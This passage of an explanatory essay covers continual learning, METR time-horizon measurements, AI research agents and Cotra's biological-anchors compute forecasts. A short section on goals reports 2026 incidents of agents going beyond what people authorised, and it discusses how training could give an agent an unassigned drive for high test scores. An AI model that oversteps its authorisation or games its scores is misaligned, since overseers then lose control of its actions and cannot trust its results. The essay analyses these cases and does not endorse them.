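### Retraining and learning in use

Developers have to change a model's weights to change what it can do without notes. The established method is to retrain the model every few months on a mixture of old and new material. This resembles the replay that McClelland and colleagues described, except that the brain does it every night. The model keeps its general skills and gains new ones, which take up no space in its context window. But it learns nothing between updates, and one customer's preferences usually have no effect on the next version.

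Retraining a model on all its past data also requires keeping that data, which Bosch, the German manufacturer, can't do with the sensor data from its machines. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning methods on five years of Bosch's data, during which the company introduced 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at predicting maintenance for the old ones. The methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Narrow products of this kind are already on sale. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes an MVTec feature that lets industrial vision software adapt as a production line changes.

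Among language models, Cursor's Tab comes closest to learning while in use. It suggests a programmer's next edit, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. In September 2025 Cursor said it could release a new version and collect the data for the next one within about two hours. The version it announced then made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. These are Cursor's own figures, but they show that frequent updates can work in a commercial product.

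Cursor avoids the worst of the forgetting by combining data from many users before each update. Javed counts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because he might want to teach his own copy of the model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people. That copy would learn from a single user's stream of examples, and naive updates on such a stream destroy old knowledge.

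Researchers have tried smaller updates too. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes a 2025 method from MIT in which a language model writes its own training notes and updates its weights on them. A one-billion-parameter model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%, but the MIT researchers had chosen puzzles that such a model could solve with the right training, which makes the result less impressive. They also found that performance on earlier material declined as the updates accumulated.

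An October 2026 Mint column reports that AI companies still freeze their general-purpose models before release, and speculates that safety concerns are probably the reason. Safety may be part of it, because a model that has learned from users for six months is no longer the one its developers tested. But models can also forget what they learned earlier when they are trained on new material, which seems at least as good an explanation.

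### How much does the gap matter?

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on every part of this ability in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a prominent attempt by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to measure general intelligence. The paper divides human cognitive ability into ten areas worth 10% each. One is long-term memory storage, with tests such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday or summarising the end of a draft it read the day before. Despite scoring zero in this area, GPT-5 scored 57% overall, an average of about 63% in the other nine.

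Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions should count as generally intelligent, whatever its average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with other kinds of average, including the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so one zero pulls the result down to almost nothing. The right average depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The zero describes what the model itself retains and is a poor guide to what a finished product can do, because a chatbot with a file of notes could pass some of these tests, such as remembering an address.

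Patel thinks the gap matters more than almost anything else. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of raw intelligence. He expected that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. In a later essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that AI companies were paying to train models on web browsers and Excel. He argues that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. That argument is too simple, since a company might sensibly pay for skills it can sell now even if it expects a better method in two years. Sutton goes further. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Patel that language models are the wrong place to start because they learn to imitate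 people and don't adjust when something unexpected happens.

Amodei thinks that broad training and long contexts may be enough. His best example is programming. A new employee might need six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model can read it into its context window, and he says that unfamiliarity with the code is not among the main complaints he hears about Claude Code. Amodei sells the product, so his impression isn't independent evidence. Patel replies that programming is a special case, because the code itself records most of what a newcomer has to learn. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a more general version of Amodei's argument, suggesting that a frozen model with good enough notes might manage without learning as brains do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

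Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's first essay, agrees that learning on the job is very useful but thinks machines are worse at it only in degree. People notice what went well or badly and adjust. A model could do the same through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success, but it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. Greenblatt suspected that some fine-tuning would already solve Patel's podcast-editing problems, but that nobody had turned it into a convenient product.

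Much of this disagreement is about how much of what an employee learns in six months can be written down. A company could test this by giving the same job to a new employee and an AI system that keeps notes, then comparing their work in the first week and the 26th. Patel's objection would be much weaker if the system improved as much as the person did, but it would stand if the system got no better, even if the system had started at a higher level. Results from short tasks can't settle this, because the tasks end before a person would have learned much.

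Not everyone who sees continual learning as a main obstacle expects it to last long. In June 2025, Patel put even odds on AI learning white-collar jobs as well as a person does by 2032. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, replied with even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. He imagined crude methods coming first, with fine-tuning every week and eventually every day. In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expected early versions within a year, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving the problem within one or two years. Sutton says AGI could take 5, 10 or even 20 years and that his own design can't yet be built, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026).

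These forecasts differ partly because nobody knows whether the solution needs a new kind of network. In an essay summarised by the Russian news report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind lists continual learning among the remaining limits of current models. He says researchers haven't agreed on whether improving existing designs will be enough.

### What copies can share

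Identical copies of a neural network can each learn something different and then share it, an advantage that no brain has. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the training methods behind modern neural networks, has pointed this out since 2023. He compared it to 10,000 people who would all know something as soon as one of them had learned it.

Developers already use this method in training. Thousands of chips hold copies of the same network, and each processes different text. The changes that each copy would make to the weights are averaged and applied to every copy, so each learns from text it never processed. Brains can't do this because no two are wired the same way, so the strength of a synapse in one person's brain would mean nothing in another's. People have to explain or demonstrate what they know. At Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second for human behaviour, passing on a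 trillion 16-bit numbers would take about 50,000 years.

Patel expects continual learning to be enormously powerful once it works, because copies of one model could take different jobs across the economy and combine what they learned, so a single system would in effect learn every job at once. Greenblatt adds that this might happen more slowly if learning from few examples turns out to need a lot of computation.

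Averaging works in training because the copies start each step with identical weights and make only small changes. After six months in different jobs, the copies' weights would have diverged, and merging them could overwrite what each had learned, much as task B overwrote task A. Their owners might also refuse, since a law firm wouldn't want its clients' secrets to end up in a rival's copy. Frozen models can already share written notes, which avoids the overwriting problem, but notes can hold only knowledge that people or machines can put into words.

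## Do today's AI systems think and act independently?

The best-known argument that machines cannot think for themselves comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* quotes her remark, in Note G, that the engine had "no pretension to originate anything". In her view, it could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

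Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave two replies to Lovelace. One was that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out all the consequences of his own instructions. A commentary from the University of Birmingham calls it peculiar that he turned a remark about originating things into one about surprising people. The criticism seems fair, because surprise depends on the observer as much as on the machine, and even a pocket calculator surprises someone who guessed the answer wrong.

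Turing's other reply to Lovelace is stronger. He suggested building a program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher, he said, would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine. Modern neural networks fit this description well. Nobody knows how to write down the rules for translating a novel, so a model that translates one is doing something people don't know how to order a machine to do, in Lovelace's sense.

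Turing responded to Lovelace's point about originating things by comparing minds to atomic piles. He suggested that an idea put into most minds produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, like a neutron entering a pile too small to sustain a reaction. In a few minds, a single idea can set off a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could build such a machine.

People who say that AI isn't independent may mean that it can't finish a long job without help, that all its ideas come from people, or that it doesn't choose its own goals. These limitations don't always go together, even in people. A reliable contractor can work alone for weeks without having an original idea, and an industrial chemist can make discoveries for years on problems an employer chose.

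### Long tasks without help

The most widely cited measurements of unaided work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. One way to write that curve is

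*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that OpenAI's o3 model had reached about 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. Progress since then has been faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated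 about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

The estimates have become less certain as the horizons have grown. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and it more often has to guess how long they take a person. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It said its June measurements for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The best models are nearly beyond the range this test can measure, so results after Mythos are not reliable evidence of a trend.

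METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

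A horizon of 16 hours describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so an agent doesn't have an even chance on each one. On tasks of about its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

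Equal proportional increases in the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

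### What happens at higher reliability

Few employers would leave a worker unsupervised who failed half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which by the formula is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). Naam puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and press reports in May put it nearer three. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 4, then *b* is 1, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

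Real work also seems to be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents working on their own completed 46% of its research staff's two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI says that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

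Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, using a middle value for each range of task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points allow only a rough fit, but Naam also gets 16 minutes after adjusting OpenAI's data for vague requests and faulty tools. He puts Google's equivalent at about nine minutes. His projections of METR's horizons to current models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

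Part of that gap exists because the two sides measure human time differently. METR's testers are new to each task, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code, and Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the rest of the gap. If one request in five were too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent would fall short of 80% even on the shortest tasks. Naam tries to correct for this, so his figure depends on how large the correction should be.

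In OpenAI's data, AI agents' success depends more on the type of task than on its length. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate only from 46% to 35%, but the rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves finished models. Agents had a 69% success rate on communication tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The same article reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

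Benjamin Grewe's statement that AI cannot complete tasks entirely on its own is therefore no longer true in general, though it still holds for most of the research jobs over two hours that OpenAI's staff give to agents. METR's figures are better evidence of the trend because METR gives every model the same tasks. OpenAI's figures are better evidence of how much help agents need at work. Both sets of figures have risen quickly this year.

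### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a machine can have ideas of its own, since it can't copy a proof that doesn't exist. Until this year, though, outsiders had little way of knowing how often AI systems tried these problems and failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that records failures as well as successes.

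The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, some easy and some central to whole fields. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. A solution to any of them by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. AI systems attempting these problems must write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation, 72 hours and no internet access, though it can consult an offline library of mathematics papers.

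GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to five. None of those proofs cost more than $1,400, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in all because most attempts failed.

Most professional mathematicians would probably score zero under the conditions that produced the 3% score. The rules also make the problems harder than they were for Erdős's colleagues, who could cite known theorems without proving them again. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof was 18 pages long, and a later translation into Lean was 1.2 million lines.

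Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The release shows what OpenAI's systems can do at their best, but not how often they succeed within a fixed budget, which Epoch AI set out to measure. In September, OpenAI also announced that a model had proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would be a far bigger discovery if it holds up.

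These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that machines originate nothing. Astra used techniques from the literature, as mathematicians do, but nobody had given it the proofs. People did supply the questions, however, and stated each one precisely enough for a program to check the answer.

### Research without an answer key

A proof checker can't verify the answers to most research questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for experiments, a computer and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

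The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The authors still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The agents seem to have had more trouble testing and revising their ideas than coming up with them. They proposed directions close to the ones the authors had taken, and one paper got its highest mark, 3 out of 4, for originality. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course much afterwards. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half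 of their model budget unspent, although neither paper met the agents' own standard.

The agents could see that an experiment was inadequate, but they rarely used that knowledge to design the next one. In Turing's terms, their ideas died away instead of setting off others. A good researcher often learns something from a failed experiment that suggests a better one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Ordinary peer review avoids these biases but has others. A system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But when NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. One passing score out of three is therefore weak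 evidence of research ability.

METR's November tests offer some independent support for the finding about judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kirgis and colleagues used models that predate GPT-6 Astra, so their result may already understate what the best systems can do.

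### What the laboratories report

AI companies say their systems do a good deal of independent research in-house. OpenAI said in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic said the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

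Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models as raters. Humans also supervised the work that Claude led. OpenAI says that "People still set our research priorities", and that people judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI's claim doesn't conflict with the rejected papers, since an intern who does well-defined tasks may still be unable to run a project.

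An outside review of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. From August to October, METR examined the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and less through its fully autonomous contributions. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

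Researchers can value an AI system highly even if it doesn't work independently. In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra.

That may be starting to change. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one pretraining researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a handful of employees, and it's hard to say who had an idea that came out of a conversation. But they fit the other evidence, in which AI systems contribute ideas more readily when a person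 picks out the good ones.

### Choosing goals

A mathematician can decide that a problem is boring and take up another, or give up mathematics altogether. Researchers have tried for decades to build machines that choose what to do next, drawing on the psychological concept of intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake. Around 1950, Harry Harlow found that monkeys repeatedly took mechanical puzzles apart without a food reward.

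The usual method is to reward a machine for what it learns instead of for completing a task. Pathak and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), rewarded a program whenever it failed to predict the effect of its own actions. This drove it towards unfamiliar situations. With no points or other reward from the game, it learned to get through about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

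Rewarding prediction errors has a weakness, because some things never become predictable. Burda and colleagues showed this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television with randomly changing pictures in a virtual maze. Every new picture was a surprise, so the television kept distracting the program from exploring the maze.

An older approach avoids this by rewarding progress. If the prediction error was *e*₁ earlier and is *e*₂ now, the reward is *e*₁ − *e*₂. Random pictures give no reward because the error never falls, and familiar things give none because the error is already near zero. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner gave this kind of reward to a robot dog on a baby's play mat. Without instructions about what to practise, the robot progressed from simple movements to handling the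 toys around it, in a sequence its designers hadn't programmed.

Researchers in open-ended learning try to build systems that keep finding new things to do. Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. The random television doesn't qualify because what it shows isn't learnable. Voyager, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to play *Minecraft*, proposed its own next task based on its surroundings and possessions, and saved the programs that worked as reusable skills. It found over three times as many different items as earlier systems.

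So machines can set themselves intermediate goals, which can help them learn. But in each case people chose the aim that those goals served. Voyager's designers told it to discover as many diverse things as possible, and the robot dog couldn't replace learning progress with another aim. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, keeps new versions according to their scores on programming tests that it can't change.

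### Breaking rules is different from having goals

In 2026, agents from more than one developer went beyond what people had authorised them to do. These incidents don't prove that AI systems now have goals of their own, because an agent can break rules while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. A courier who runs a red light to deliver a parcel on time is still working for the courier company. Training that rewards results can lead an agent to break rules in this way if it doesn't reliably penalise forbidden methods.

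Researchers could look for the difference by changing the assignment, though a break-in does the same damage either way. If the forbidden behaviour disappears when it no longer helps with the task, it was probably a means to an end. If the agent keeps pursuing the same aim in unrelated tasks, even when this harms its assigned work, that would be evidence of a goal that nobody assigned. Training could produce such a goal by accident. For example, an agent rewarded for high test scores might come to seek high scores everywhere. The goal would be the agent's own in the sense that no person wanted it, though the agent wouldn't have chosen it either.

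### Where do people's goals come from?

The fact that a machine's goals come from its training is a poor reason to deny that they are its own. By that standard, people would have no goals of their own either. Evolution gave us hunger and curiosity, and parents, teachers and friends supplied much of the rest. Turing made a similar point about ideas when he wrote that nobody can be certain their original work didn't grow from a seed planted by teaching.

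People and AI systems are more likely to differ in what happens to their goals after they acquire them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people are distinctive because they have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish they didn't. People act on these desires about desires, often against their genes or upbringing, as when they use contraception or leave their parents' religion.

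Language models can discuss whether a goal is worth having, and they sometimes refuse requests. But a refusal usually follows values that developers deliberately trained in, and today's models can do little to make a change of mind last. A chatbot also doesn't start anything by itself. This difference is shallow, because a developer can run a model in a loop that prompts it to find something to do, as Voyager's developers did. The limits on lasting change are more serious, but they will weaken if continual learning improves.

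Developers also have more power over a model than parents have over a teenager. They can test thousands of copies, retrain the ones they dislike, and restore earlier versions. They use that power mainly to make models follow instructions, since few customers would pay for an accounting system that pursued its own goals instead of doing the accounts. Current products rarely choose their own goals partly because developers prevent it for commercial and safety reasons, so this rarity is little evidence of what machines could be built to do.

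General AI may not need such goals. If it is defined by results, it only has to do people's work, and most of that work already serves goals chosen by an employer or a customer. An AI system would have to finish long projects reliably and recognise when its results aren't good enough, but it could do both without choosing the projects itself.

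## What does the brain tell us about the computation needed to build general AI?

An AI system that does people's work needs computation both to train it and to run it. Most comparisons of brains with computers cover only running it. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is right, a single H100 can do as much arithmetic per second as a brain, but training a model worth running on it takes far more computation.

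### Running a model and training one

A standard language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because tracing errors back through the network requires roughly twice as much arithmetic as producing the output. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, floating-point operations (FLOP), which is also Epoch AI's estimate.

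Running the finished model takes about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, it needs 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or less than 1% of an H100's 16-bit peak (though the parameters wouldn't fit in one chip's memory). One copy would have to run at this speed for about 150,000 years to use as much computation as its training did. A cluster that could train the model in 100 days could run about half a million copies at this speed. A developer could therefore own enough hardware to run a human-level model long before it owned enough to train one.

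A brain has no separate training run, so the closest equivalent is all the computation it performs while its owner grows up.

### A lifetime of computation

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, worked out this total in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would do 10^24 FLOP in that time. Higher estimates of the brain's speed give totals of 10^26 FLOP at 10^17 FLOP/s and 10^30 FLOP at Dettmers's 10^21 FLOP/s.

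| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^17 | Lifetimes at 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | 0.6 | 0.00006 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| Largest run in late 2026, if the trend held | 4 × 10^27 | 4,000 | 40 | 0.004 |

The first three figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and OpenAI has not confirmed those for its models. The last row is an extrapolation. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known and says that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Colossus 2 could do 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak, so the hardware for a run of that size exists.

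On the low estimate of the brain's speed, GPT-4 was trained with about 20 human lifetimes' worth of computation and still wasn't a general AI by most definitions. So a reasonable learning method won't necessarily produce general intelligence when given a lifetime's computation, but the right method still might, since people manage with that much.

The brain may have a better learning method, which would fit the evidence on how much text models need. But a person also starts with whatever evolution built in, which the lifetime total leaves out. The brain may also do more than 10^15 FLOP/s. If it does 10^17, GPT-4's training used only a fifth of a lifetime's computation. If it does 10^21, Dettmers's figure, even the training run extrapolated for late 2026 would use less than half a percent, and machines would seem to learn more per operation than brains do. So anyone who uses Dettmers's figure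 to argue that machines lack computation can't also claim that brains learn more from each operation.

Larger training runs haven't reliably brought models closer to generality, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, although Epoch AI estimates it took three times as much computation to train as GPT-4. Much of the progress since then has come from training models to reason at length before they answer.

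### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra thought a lifetime's computation was probably too little, so she also considered several other biological quantities. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies, used throughout the economy, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She told AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, that such a model was "not necessarily full blown AGI".

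She first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Each biological anchor gives a different estimate.

Cotra's **lifetime estimate** began at 10^24 FLOP, which she raised about a thousandfold for three reasons. GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, babies may be born with knowledge that a machine would have to learn, and human inventions tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. She then ruled out the lowest values because some company would probably have built general AI already if so little computation were enough. That raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

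The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, performing about 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 of them alive at a time for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

**Neural network.** Here Cotra imagined a network somewhat larger than the brain and asked how much training it would need if it learned the way existing networks do. Her formula was

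training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. She set *F* at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14 if the model does as much arithmetic per parameter as existing networks. *K* and *α* describe how much more data larger networks need. With *α* at about 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

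*H*, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a company might not get it for years. Cotra didn't know how long the horizon would be, so she split this anchor into three. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium up to about a week and a half, and the long up to 32 years.

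**Genome.** This anchor keeps *F* at 10^16 but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that engineers might find rules for building a network that are as compact as evolution's. Each training example would still require years of experience.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
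| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her examples, a developer devotes a share *q* of the training data to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on. Nobody had evidence that could settle the value of *q*, and the effective horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8 but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if *q* is 0.2.

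Some of the weights depended on what AI could do in 2020. Cotra doubted the genome anchor partly because it implied that about $2 million would be enough to train a model that learned new video games as fast as people do, and no such model existed. She estimated that training an ordinary network to do this would cost about $200 million. GPT-6 Astra now learns unfamiliar games from as few actions as people do. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it cost to train, but the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If Astra cost that much too, its success doesn't support the genome anchor.

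### From an amount to a date

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford these amounts. According to Epoch AI's summary of her model, she assumed that:

- The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.
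- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

After 2025, these trends together would multiply the effective size of the largest affordable run by about 2.5 each year. Cotra calculated how much of her probability distribution such a run would cover in each year. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

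This method treats computation as the main obstacle. Its date could be too early if developers have enough computation but lack the right training data, or too late if someone finds a method that needs less computation than training a giant network with 2020 methods. Epoch AI describes the question as a kind of "soft upper bound" because it assumes this brute-force approach.

### How the forecast has done

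Six years later, a median of 2050 looks late to most people who follow the subject. Cotra had moved hers to 2040 by 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review, the blogger Scott Alexander checks her assumptions against what has happened since. He credits her with expecting AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, and he thinks her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were also close.

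Cotra's worst error was in algorithmic progress. Her forecast implied that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated about 3 times. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network called AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain in efficiency of about 1.7 times a year. She then assumed a slower rate because researchers would find it harder to improve on a broad goal than on a single benchmark. Alexander argues that AlexNet's task was easy and that researchers had already made the simplest improvements on it. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* similarly criticized her for spending most of her effort on the anchors and relatively little on prices, algorithms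 and spending.

She also left out the length of training runs. Developers can do more computation on the same chips by training for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Altogether, Alexander estimates that effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, rather than the expected 3.6. A millionfold increase takes about 11 years at the lower rate and about six at the higher one.

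Correcting this one group of inputs makes the date 13 years earlier. Tom Davidson had already updated Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version, the result was 2030.

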